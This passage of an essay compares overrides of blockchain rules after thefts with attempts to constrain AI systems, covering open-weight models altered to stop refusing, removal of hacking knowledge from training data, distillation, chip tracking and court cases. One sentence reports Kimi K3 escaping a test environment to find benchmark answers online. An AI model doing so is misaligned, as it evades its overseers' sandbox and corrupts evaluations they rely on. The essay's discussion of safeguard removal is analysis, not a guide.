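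The validators then discarded the last 10,961 blocks, which covered 1 hour and 54 minutes, and restarted from the block before the attack. The rollback reversed about 111.2 million dollars of the theft, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). Another 9.19 million dollars had already left Cronos, so the validators could not recover it. The rollback also cancelled every other transaction from that period and returned the attacker's own 5 million dollars, which had arrived the day before.

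Cronos called this a hard decision and argued that restarting without the rollback would have left the money with the attacker. In principle, it could instead have moved only the attacker's balances, as Ethereum did in 2016. That could have worked for the roughly $50 million still in the attacker's accounts. But the attacker had also put about $60 million into a pool where other people were trading, and had sold coins worth a few million dollars in other pools. Separating this money from everybody else's would have been harder than in 2016, when the ether was in a few known accounts.

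Molly White, who keeps a public record of failures in the cryptocurrency industry, notes that Cronos has relatively few validators and that Crypto.com controls many of them, which made the halt easy to arrange. Some critics felt the halt proved that the network hardly deserved to be called decentralised. Others objected to stopping a whole blockchain over a fault in one application written by someone else. Neither set of critics disputed that the depositors were better off. The concern is that the same small group might later want to reverse something for a worse reason.

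Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, considers a similar rewind of Bitcoin or Ethereum practically impossible. Their mathematics doesn't forbid it, but thousands of independent miners or validators around the world would have to coordinate.

### Cosmos Hub and Liquid

On 22 September 2026, an attacker took control of two applications on Neutron, a small blockchain in the Cosmos family, and with them about $9.5 million. Neutron's operators paused the blockchain, which trapped about $5 million. The attacker had already sent part of the rest to Cosmos Hub, a larger network that the attack had not affected. The Hub's validators then halted their network too, for 24 hours and 48 minutes, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage* (2026).

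During the halt, the validators agreed to take the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's currency, and put it in an account that several validator companies control jointly. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* puts the amount at 1.73 million ATOM. Earlier reports counted about 1.2 million, worth over $2.2 million. The attacker kept the $1.8 million that had reached Ethereum before the halt.

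No block disappeared, so other users lost a day of service but none of their transactions. The intervention was still large, because the validators took coins that the Hub's rules recognised as the attacker's. The Hub's code had worked, and they acted because of what had happened on another blockchain.

Liquid is a *sidechain* of Bitcoin. A group of companies holds bitcoin in a shared wallet and issues matching tokens on a separate ledger with faster payments. On 6 September 2026, somebody withdrew 3,998.5 of the roughly 4,200 bitcoin in that wallet, worth about 320 million dollars. The withdrawal included a message whose senders called themselves "whitehats", meaning hackers who intend to help.

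The operators halted Liquid and switched off the computers connecting it to Bitcoin, and Blockstream, the company that develops Liquid, asked exchanges to stop accepting Liquid's tokens (White, *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network*). None of this affected the missing bitcoin, which was already on a network they didn't control. Narula (2026) stressed that Bitcoin itself was not compromised. The hackers returned 3,400 bitcoin, or 85 percent, once Blockstream confirmed that it had repaired the faulty computers, according to Cointelegraph's *Liquid Recovers 85% of Bitcoin Withdrawn in Exploit* (2026). They kept about 598, worth nearly 48 million dollars. Liquid's operators could stop their own network, but they recovered most of the bitcoin by persuading the hackers to return it.

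### Parity and Bybit: money that stayed lost

In November 2017, an Ethereum user destroyed a program that hundreds of other people's wallets depended on. The software company Parity had designed these wallets to share a single library contract, which contained the instructions for moving money. Nobody had claimed ownership of the library, so the user was able to claim it, apparently while experimenting, and then call the function that deleted it. The wallets still held their ether but could no longer send it.

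Parity counted 587 wallets with 513,774 ether, worth about 150 million dollars at the time and nearly 1.3 billion at late August 2026 prices. More than half of the ether belonged to a foundation led by Gavin Wood, who had co-founded Parity.

EIP-999, a proposal published in April 2018, would have used a hard fork to put a repaired copy of the library at its old address, without taking anyone's money or cancelling any transactions. In a vote weighted by ether, about 55 percent opposed it and 39 percent supported it. Opponents feared another split like the one in 2016, and asked why Ethereum should rescue a company from its own mistake when it had not helped many smaller victims. Parity did not go ahead against that opposition, and the ether is still frozen.

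The Bybit theft of February 2025 involved about ten times as much money. The exchange kept ether in a wallet that needed several people's signatures. Attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, altered the website where the signers viewed their transactions. The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer, but they were replacing the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled.

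Several prominent people, including BitMEX co-founder Arthur Hayes, called for Ethereum to roll back the theft. Ethereum's developers answered that this was not feasible. The DAO's attacker had to wait before withdrawing the money, whereas Bybit's attackers could spread it at once. By 2025 Ethereum was also connected to many bridges, exchanges and lending applications, so undoing a day of its history would have changed who owned what far outside the network. Bybit replaced the missing ether within days through loans and purchases, and its customers kept their deposits, which further weakened the case for an emergency fork.

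### THORChain's divided operators

Much of the Bybit money then passed through THORChain, a network that lets people exchange coins from different blockchains without going through a company. Bybit's chief executive put the share at 72 percent, or about 900 million dollars. THORChain's operators could stop this, because it takes only a few of them to halt trading in a coin. Several voted to halt ether trading, but others soon reversed the halt, and one of the main developers resigned over the reversal.

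Supporters of the reversal argued that a neutral exchange shouldn't judge its users. They also had a financial interest, since the network collected fees on every trade. Yet only a month earlier, the same operators had intervened when THORChain itself was in danger. They suspended its lending and savings services because it owed depositors about 200 million dollars that it couldn't pay.

THORChain's operators have halted it repeatedly, and one vote to reopen it passed by 19 to 18, so a single operator changing sides would have kept it closed. A user who reads that the network is decentralised would learn more from that margin than from the total number of operators.

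### When people override code

| Case | At stake (million dollars) | Time to act | Who decided | What happened | Main objection or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronos, 2026 | 120 | 103 minutes until the halt | Few validators, many under one company | Rollback | Cancelled unrelated transactions |
| Cosmos Hub, 2026 | 9.5, partly on the Hub | Short, as 1.8 million escaped | The Hub's validators | Halt, then seizure of one balance | A day's outage on a network nobody had attacked |
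| Liquid, 2026 | 320 | None, as the bitcoin had left | The member companies and Blockstream | Halt, then negotiation | Users could not withdraw |
| THORChain, 2025 | About 900 passing through | Days | A few operators, then others | Brief halt, then reopening | A developer resigned |
| Parity, 2017–18 | 150 | Unlimited | Everyone running Ethereum | Nothing | Unfair to earlier victims, risk of a split |
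| Bybit, 2025 | 1,500 | Almost none | Everyone running Ethereum | Nothing on Ethereum | Too many bystanders affected |

The requirements for an override explain these results better than the size of the loss does, since the largest theft was not reversed and one of the smallest sums led to a day-long halt. The deciders must be able to reach the money, and enough of them must agree before it moves. Agreement is easier when there are few deciders, when the losers are numerous and sympathetic, and when the repair does little harm to anyone else.

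The only indispensable condition for overriding the code seems to be the ability to act on the ledger that holds the assets. Liquid's operators could halt their own ledger but could not touch bitcoin on another one, and Cronos recovered nothing that had crossed the bridge to another ledger.

The other conditions can partly make up for one another. Cronos's repair was messy, but the people deciding were few and closely connected, and the theft had emptied an application that held almost half of the network's money. On Cosmos Hub, the people who lost money were mostly users of a different network, but the repair was clean because the coins were in one account. In Ethereum's 2016 case, many people had to agree, but all the other conditions were favourable. Parity's money stayed within reach indefinitely and its repair was probably the cleanest of all, but many people had to agree, and they had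 less reason to. The frozen ether was about half a percent of the total supply, compared with 14 percent for The DAO, and much of it belonged to people close to the company that had made the mistake.

These conditions come from the same cases they are supposed to explain, so the good fit proves little. Three other incidents provide a slightly fairer test.

MANTRA, another network in the Cosmos family, halted for more than 30 hours after a theft in August 2026 but did not roll back. The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug* (2026) reports that nobody noticed the theft for nearly four hours, and that the attacker had sent 94.7 percent of the tokens to an exchange before the halt. A rollback would have recovered very little, which is consistent with MANTRA's decision not to do one.

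On Gnosis Chain, part of the money from the 2025 Balancer theft was stuck at the attacker's address. HODL FM reports that the network adopted a hard fork that moved it to a recovery wallet, despite a debate about whether anyone should be able to change the ledger. This case fits the same pattern, because the money could still be recovered and the repair affected one address.

Flow is the most informative of the three because its operators changed their minds. After a theft of 3.9 million dollars, they planned a rollback. Particle.news' *Flow Abandons Rollback After $3.9M Exploit, Starts Phased Recovery* reports that bridge operators objected. Suppose a user had sent 100 tokens from Flow to another blockchain during the period to be erased. The rollback would have returned the 100 tokens on Flow, and the user would also have kept the 100 on the other blockchain. A user who had moved tokens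 in the opposite direction would have lost them on both. Flow instead kept its history, destroyed the counterfeit tokens and temporarily restricted the accounts involved. Flow's operators could have imposed the rollback, but they dropped it once a cleaner repair was available.

All of this evidence comes from reported incidents. Journalists write about a blockchain that stops, but not about the contracts that paid out as written on the same day, or about a victim who asked the validators for help and got no answer. Several of the cases come from a few months of 2026 and from networks that use the same software. The cases are good evidence of what makes an override possible, but they can't be used to estimate what share of code-enforced constraints people eventually override.

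### Constraints that have held

Bitcoin's limit on its own supply is the best-known constraint of this kind still in force. The software lets miners create 50 new bitcoin with each block for the first 210,000 blocks, then 25 for the next 210,000, and so on, halving each time. The total can never exceed

210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21 million

Bitcoin miners would earn more if they raised the limit on new coins, but even a majority of them cannot do it alone. Exchanges, businesses and many ordinary users run software that checks each block and rejects any that creates too many coins. Miners who ignored the limit would be paid in coins that these people did not accept, and everyone who already owns bitcoin has a reason not to accept them.

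The limit failed once, in August 2010, when somebody exploited an error in how the code handled very large numbers and created about 184 billion bitcoin in one transaction. Developers released a correction within hours, and miners switched to it and built a replacement chain without the transaction, discarding about half a day of history. The 21 million limit survives partly because people overrode the code that broke it. Bitcoin was then small and worth little, so the few people involved could agree quickly. In 2018 a developer found another error that could have allowed extra coins, and developers fixed it before anyone used it on Bitcoin.

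A dispute in 2017 tested a different rule, the limit on how much data each block may contain. More than 50 companies and miners with over 80 percent of the network's computing power signed an agreement to double the limit. Many users and most of the developers of Bitcoin's main software refused, and the organisers cancelled the change in November for lack of wider support. The dispute is stronger evidence than the supply limit, because wealthy and well-organised participants actually tried to change the rule and failed.

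Both rules are simple, thousands of people check them independently, and anyone who breaks them does so publicly. Many of those people would also lose money if the supply rule changed. A contract that matters to only a handful of people has no comparable group defending it, even if it runs on the same network.

### Buying the power to override

Neutron's token holders could vote to hand control of applications to a new owner, so the attacker did not need a bug. The network had gone into long-term maintenance in June, and its tokens had become cheap. According to *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026), the attacker spent $20,199 on tokens and passed a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover". Despite the title, this was an ordinary purchase of votes. The attacker committed the tokens 12 minutes before voting closed, too late for anybody to organise a response.

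The applications held about 9.5 million dollars, or 470 times the price of the vote. Even after the halts, the attacker kept about 1.8 million dollars, nearly 90 times the cost. This fell far short of Szabo's standard that breaking a lock should cost more than the contents are worth. The designers had tied the cost of an attack to the price of a token, which fell when people lost interest in the network, but the money stayed in the applications.

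Low turnout can have a similar effect without any purchase. White reports in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* that two wallets took part in a vote on whether to close Abracadabra, a lending project. An earlier vote with similarly few participants had given control to a new group that promised to revive the project. Within weeks, wallets that the project controlled moved about $8.3 million out of its treasury without explanation.

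Attackers can also deceive the people who can override the code. Bybit's signers could replace their wallet's program, and the attackers tricked them into doing so. Requiring several signatures didn't help, because the signers all relied on the same altered website. Travers Smith similarly writes that the attack on Kelp and another like it exploited the way people governed the applications rather than errors in the code.

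An emergency power to override the code can also be stolen, and stealing it can be easier than breaking the code. Removing the power would leave mistakes like Parity's without a remedy. Anyone judging a proposal should therefore ask how hard it would be to acquire that power, and whether it will still be hard in ten years.

### Constraints on a company's own computers

An AI company doesn't have to persuade validators to change its code, because its models, gates and their settings are usually on computers it owns or rents. An employee with the right access can change them in minutes.

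xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, gave a clear example in 2025. In February, users found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk owned xAI, and one of its executives said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. In the early hours of 14 May, somebody changed the instructions again, and Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. xAI called this an unauthorised modification and said that the person had got around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, add further checks and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

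The altered text was a prompt, so the case isn't a failure of code enforcement. But it shows who could change a major AI product without permission, and a gate whose settings were protected by the same review process would have been equally exposed. The public learned of both changes partly by luck, because anyone could ask Grok for its instructions and its strange answers appeared on a social network. If an employee had raised a spending cap or switched off a filter for one customer, outsiders might never have noticed.

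Nearly all the conditions that make an override hard on a blockchain are absent when a company controls an AI system. The company may be able to decide alone. It always has access to the system, the change is technically trivial, and the change rarely cancels anything belonging to a bystander. The company also doesn't need a sympathetic victim to justify the override, because a commercial reason is enough. If a limit makes its product slower or less useful than a competitor's, the company has an ongoing reason to loosen it.

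Putting the rule on a blockchain would not by itself change this. Suppose the 2,000-euro cap is stored on Ethereum, where nobody can edit it, and the travel agency's gate reads it before each payment. The agency can still replace the gate with one that doesn't read the cap. It would help if the family's money were also in a smart contract that enforced the cap, because the agency could then spend it only through the contract. But an outside contract can't block actions on the agency's own machines, such as reading a file or running a model.

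The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* narrows the problem by letting the family confirm which software the machine is running. If the agency swapped the software, the family could notice and refuse to continue. But the check can't stop the agency from switching the machine off, or from running the same agent without a gate on another machine for another client.

Central control also has the advantage of speed. xAI could correct Grok's instructions the same day, whereas the owners of the Parity wallets have waited nine years for a fix. If a limit on an AI is faulty or too weak, people will want to repair it as quickly as xAI did. But the same access would let the company remove a limit that works.

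## Whether the constraint can be copied away

People can escape a constraint without changing it by copying the project and continuing with a different version. Programmers call this a "fork", though they also use the word for a change to a blockchain's rules. The original keeps its rules, but people who dislike them can use the copy instead. In August 2017, people who wanted larger Bitcoin blocks copied the ledger, raised the block size limit on their copy and named it Bitcoin Cash, while Bitcoin kept its own limit.

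### The two Ethereums since 2016

When Ethereum split into two ledgers over The DAO, everyone who owned ether then owned it on both. Six days later, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Ethereum Foundation would focus its resources on the new ledger. Most software also selected the new ledger by default. The foundation did not try to stop the old one, and Buterin wrote that it had never opposed copies of Ethereum.

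The old ledger, Ethereum Classic, still runs, and nobody has reversed the attack there. In August 2026, The Block's *Ethereum Classic (ETC) USD Price* listed its coins at $7.86 each, or about $1.2 billion in total, and ranked it 70th among cryptocurrencies. At that price, the roughly 3.6 million ether the attacker took would be worth about $28 million, around half their value on the day of the theft.

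People trade Ethereum Classic's coin but hardly use its ledger for contracts. In 2026, Ethereum's financial applications held about 60 billion dollars and Ethereum Classic's held 150,000 dollars, according to the cryptocurrency site Crypto News Navigator. About 515 computers keep the Ethereum Classic ledger, compared with several thousand for Ethereum. Ethereum Classic also returned less to investors over ten years, about 561 percent compared with about 18,670 percent for Ethereum, according to AllMind AI's *3 Things Investors Need to Know About Ethereum Classic in 2026*.

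Ethereum Classic also became easier to attack because most of its miners had left. In January 2019 and again in August 2020, attackers gained control of more than half of its mining power. They could then send coins to an exchange, sell them, and replace the latest blocks with a version in which they had never sent the coins. The first attack cost its victims about 1.1 million dollars and the second more than 7 million. The ledger's founders had forbidden anyone to reverse its history, but that rule holds only while honest miners control most of the mining power.

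These figures do not prove that users prefer a ledger on which people can reverse a theft. The new ledger had the foundation's support, the familiar name and the default settings, and many later users probably never thought about The DAO. But most people ended up using the new ledger even though the old rule survived on the original one.

### Copying a ledger and copying a model

Anyone can copy Bitcoin's software and raise the supply limit from 21 million to 42 million. The copy would work, but its coins would buy nothing until other people accepted them.

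The same is true of the escrow for the machine, which holds 50,000 dollars in USDC. If its network split, both ledgers would show a deposit of 50,000 USDC. Circle has the dollars to back only one set of tokens, so it would redeem the tokens on one ledger, and a seller paid on the other would get nothing of value.

When Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, some of them carried on with a copy called EthereumPoW. Crypto News Navigator reports that by March 2026 its coin had fallen 99.8 percent from its peak, only about 12 computers were running the network, and two large exchanges had dropped the coin.

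An AI model does not depend on agreement in this way. It is a large file of numbers, and a copy can write a program or answer a chemistry question for one person working alone. If the original refuses certain requests and the copy doesn't, the limit is gone for whoever has the copy, even if everyone else keeps using the original.

Still, a copy is not always as useful as the original. Running one costs money, for a start. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A compressed version, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, stores most of them in about 2.5 bits each, so the whole model needs roughly

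2.8 trillion × 2.5 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 875 billion bytes

A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,128 billion bytes of memory, so the model fits on one machine. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, but people can rent one by the hour. The cost may put off a curious teenager, but not a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group. Much smaller models run on an ordinary laptop.

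A copy also misses the developer's later improvements, so it gradually falls behind. But a model that was already dangerous when people downloaded it will be just as capable next year, and the developer can't strengthen a weak safeguard in copies that other people hold. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder, says the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

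The most important difference is whether the gate controls access to something outside the model. The family's gate holds the card details, so somebody who copied the travel agent and ran it without the gate would have a capable agent but couldn't use it to spend the family's money. The same goes for a gate in front of hospital records or a laboratory's equipment. Such a gate works against any number of copies because every copy needs the gate to reach what it protects. It doesn't help when the model can produce everything the harm requires by itself, such as instructions for a weapon or a program that breaks into computers.

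### Altered open-weight models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Within weeks, the American search company Perplexity published an altered version called R1 1776 that answers questions on those subjects. The model's page, Perplexity AI's *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples covering these subjects and reports that the altered model matched the original in mathematics and reasoning. People downloaded the altered model about 57,000 times in one month.

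DeepSeek could not have kept this restriction in place. Many people would be glad to see it go, but a developer would have been equally unable to keep a restriction that most people support.

Other alterations make a model stop refusing harmful requests in general. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Other users had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed versions that run on cheaper computers, an average of 2.4 for each original. Merged models and harmful training data brought the total to 12,360 entries. These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the entries and the count is of entries rather than distinct models.

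The number of altered models is growing quickly. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, found over 6,000 models on the site that had been altered in one particular way, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 altered models on unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation and criminal instructions. The altered models complied far more often than unaltered ones, which complied with 19.2 percent of the requests on average.

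None of this measures how much harm people do with these models. The models usually run on the user's own computer, where the developer can't see what anyone asks. Some uses are legitimate, such as security research or police work that simulates an attack. 10a Labs found 1,643 published applications built on altered models and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve either purpose.

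Websites that host models have some influence, because three accounts published 52 percent of the compressed versions. One of these accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. But removing an original doesn't remove the copies that people have put on other accounts and sites. A licence can also restrict what people do with a copy. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3. However, a company with a legal department has much more reason to obey that licence than an anonymous user does.

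### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can strip a refusal out of a model, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Nobody has to enforce this limit, and every copy of the model has it.

Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. The company then tested several models on exploiting real software flaws, with results reported by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

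| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without the removal, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the removal took away only 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth, so the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

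This is probably a hard case for the method. Breaking into software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot was training the model to be a better programmer. A model that understands programs well can work out many attacks it has never read about. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training, according to the announcement on its Kimi website, so the removal could not take out anything K3 had already learned.

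The method looks more promising for knowledge that a model can't easily work out for itself, such as the details of making a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the data for the first and largest stage of training prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly. However, the report describes current techniques for making such models safe as immature.

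Even then, the limit may not last, because a person with the weights and the missing material can train the model on that material. Moonshot's 81 percent doesn't measure how much work that would take. An agent with internet access can also look up material that was left out of its training. In August, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and found the answers to a benchmark online.

A person who wants help with hacking doesn't need to restore the knowledge removed from K3.1 Pro, because DeepSeek is also free and already scores slightly higher. Removing knowledge from one open model achieves little unless the developers of every comparable model do the same, which would make each model somewhat less useful.

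The Moonshot result therefore suggests that a developer can lower a dangerous ability somewhat without ruining the model. The released version still scored 65.7 percent on a demanding programming test, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But the result doesn't justify relying on removal alone to contain an ability as general as hacking.

### Keeping the model on the company's servers

A developer can prevent most copying by never publishing the weights. Users of a closed model send their requests to the company's computers, so the company can screen every request, watch for misuse, and strengthen a weak filter for everybody at once. But the company can also loosen the limit on its own.

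People can still copy a model in two ways. Someone can steal the weights, which gives them the whole model. Or a competitor can collect many of the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called *distillation*. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

If the accusation is true, it may also explain, as The Decoder suggests, why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a collection of its model's answers would contain few examples of such help. The limit on the original model would then have partly carried over to the imitation, although nobody designed it to. The limit wouldn't have lasted long, since Moonshot's next model solved 81 percent of the hacking tasks a few months later.

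Closed models also keep their lead for only a limited time. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, with the gap shrinking. A limit on a closed model can therefore give society some months to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws the model can find. It can't keep an ability out of reach permanently if other developers later publish models that have it.

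### Constraints in the chips

Every copy of a large model has to run on chips, and only a few companies design chips that can run the largest models at a useful speed. A constraint built into those chips could therefore apply even to copies that nobody has registered.

The Chip Security Act, the proposal closest to becoming law in the United States, would require the Commerce Department to order either location tracking or monitored inventories for advanced AI chips that leave the country, to make smuggling to China harder. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed the package.

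The bill would allow several kinds of check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of the buildings, statements by the companies that own the chips, and signals from the chips themselves. One way to use such signals is to time them. A server in Singapore sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

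300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away

The chip could be in Malaysia, as its owner claims, but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but the only way to make it seem closer is to extract its secret key and answer from another machine.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about this. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The announcement makes the claim of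 infeasibility hard to maintain, at least for software tracking in cooperative data centres. It is weaker evidence that tracking would work against a smuggler, who has physical possession of the chip and a strong motive to tamper with it.

Location checks would not stop anyone from running an altered model, because a chip can be where its owner says it is and still run a model that refuses nothing. To prevent that, the chip would have to check the model. A manufacturer could, for example, design it to run only models with a digital signature from an approved developer. Changing the parameters would invalidate the signature, so an altered copy would not start. This would deal with copying more directly than anything else considered so far, but whoever controlled the list of approved developers would decide whether anybody could run R1 1776 or any other model on those chips.

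A remote shut-off would let someone disable chips after a theft or an emergency. None of the checks in the Chip Security Act would do this, and Nvidia strongly opposes the idea. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a "kill switch" in chips would create a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can switch off. A few days before Reber's statement, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspicions that its chips could already be shut off remotely.

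Reber's security argument is serious because the same shut-off could reach chips in hospitals, banks and power companies, which would make the key far more valuable to an attacker than most of the admin keys stolen from blockchain projects. A manufacturer could split the key among several organisations, but it would still need trustworthy keyholders. Letting each chip's owner hold part of the key would allow the owner to veto a shut-off.

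Hardware constraints would also take years to have much effect. The millions of chips already in use would not contain them, and manufacturers can't always fix flaws in chips they have already sold. The constraints would not affect small models at all, and better compression keeps reducing the hardware that large models need. Chip controls are therefore most useful against projects that need thousands of chips, such as training a new frontier model, and much less useful against one person with a downloaded copy.

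## What courts, regulators and governments can compel

Suppose the seller in the escrow example forges the courier's delivery record and collects the 50,000 dollars for a machine that never left the factory. The program has finished and will not reverse the payment. But the buyer can sue, and a judge can order the seller to repay the money, Circle to freeze the tokens, or an exchange to hand over whatever the seller has deposited there. None of these orders changes the program. They achieve little if nobody can find the seller, or if the money is in a country whose courts won't help.

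Some cryptocurrency users argue that a judge has no reason to interfere, because everyone who uses a program accepts its results in advance. Courts and regulators have considered this argument several times and have sometimes accepted it.

### Securities law and The DAO

The DAO's terms put its code above every other document. The US investment regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), looked instead at what the investors had done. In its July 2017 report, it applied a 1946 Supreme Court test, under which people are buying a security if they put money into a common enterprise and expect a profit from the efforts of others.

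Although the fund was supposed to have no managers, the SEC found that investors relied on the efforts of others, namely Slock.it and the curators, who decided which proposals reached a vote. It also found that thousands of holders who didn't know one another's names could hardly control the fund by voting. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities and that automating a business with smart contracts does not take it outside securities law.

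The SEC brought no charges, so no court tested its reasoning in this case. It has since dropped many of its lawsuits against cryptocurrency companies because it now considers fewer tokens to be securities, but it has not accepted that software can exempt its users from the law.

### Eisenberg and the word "borrow"

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. He traded with himself to inflate the price of Mango's token, MNGO, and then borrowed other people's coins against his position. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". Mango's token holders voted to let him keep the rest of the money and not to seek criminal charges if he returned about $67 million. The vote did not bind prosecutors, who charged him.

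A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian set all three convictions aside. He threw out the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place for the trial (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, 2025).

The wire fraud charge required a deception. Prosecutors argued that by pressing the "borrow" button, Eisenberg had falsely implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge disagreed, reasoning that Eisenberg had made no false statement to the platform because it measured the collateral's value itself. The judge also reasoned that Eisenberg had not promised to repay, since Mango had no terms of service and the button could equally have been labeled "access collateral".

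DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes the government's reply, filed on 22 December 2025. Prosecutors argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They also compare Mango's program to the software a bank uses to approve loans. People controlled both, and Mango's operators paused the platform after the attack.

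The acquittal does not establish that anything the code allows is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that what a platform's software permits can affect what its users are entitled to expect from one another, and therefore whether one of them has deceived the rest. But Subramanian did not apply that reasoning to trades that moved the price of MNGO on other exchanges, and instead judged them by their effect on the wider market.

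### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made $25 million by deceiving trading bots. The bots looked for large purchases waiting to enter Ethereum's ledger, bought the same coin just before such a purchase went through, and sold it immediately after the purchase pushed up the price.

The brothers set up more than a dozen validators. When Ethereum chose one of them to add the next block, they announced purchases of some rarely traded coins as bait. The bots spent 25 million dollars on those coins to resell them in the same block. Most validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which is supposed to keep a block's contents hidden until the validator has committed to it. The brothers sent it an invalid signature, and because of a bug it showed them the contents anyway. They then replaced their purchases with sales, which gave them the bots' money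 in exchange for coins that hardly anyone wanted.

Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025 after the jury deliberated for three days without reaching a verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a hearing in early 2026 at which the defence pointed out that Ethereum and MEV-Boost, like Mango, had no terms of service. Clarke asked whether the penalty Ethereum had charged the brothers for the invalid signature operated like a rule, and their lawyer replied that it was only a "disincentive".

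Prosecutors replied that MEV-Boost was meant, according to its published specification, to stop validators from modifying blocks, and that its developers had fixed the bug within 24 hours. As with The DAO, the developers' response to the flaw showed what they had wanted the program to do.

On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers. She found that their transactions contained no false statements and that they had not traded "on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", as The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports. She said she was not deciding whether they had acted morally or had committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged.

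The brothers' acquittal is more secure than Eisenberg's. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked. Eisenberg's jury reached a guilty verdict, which an appeals court could restore without a new trial.

Exploiting a smart contract can still lead to prison. In 2026 a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a security consultant of fraud and money laundering over the theft of more than $53 million from Uranium Finance, an exchange run by smart contracts, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*.

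The acquittals matter to anyone designing a limit on an AI because the lack of written rules helped the defence in both cases. If the family relies only on the gate and the travel agency finds a way around it, the agency can argue that it never promised not to. One sentence in an ordinary contract would remove that argument. A written rule would also help with the deposits that Tomašev and colleagues want misbehaving agents to lose, because without one, an agent's owner could describe the lost deposit as the price of what the agent did.

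### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

In 2020, Singapore's highest court considered the opposite situation, in which an exchange operator had overridden a result and the winning trader wanted it restored.

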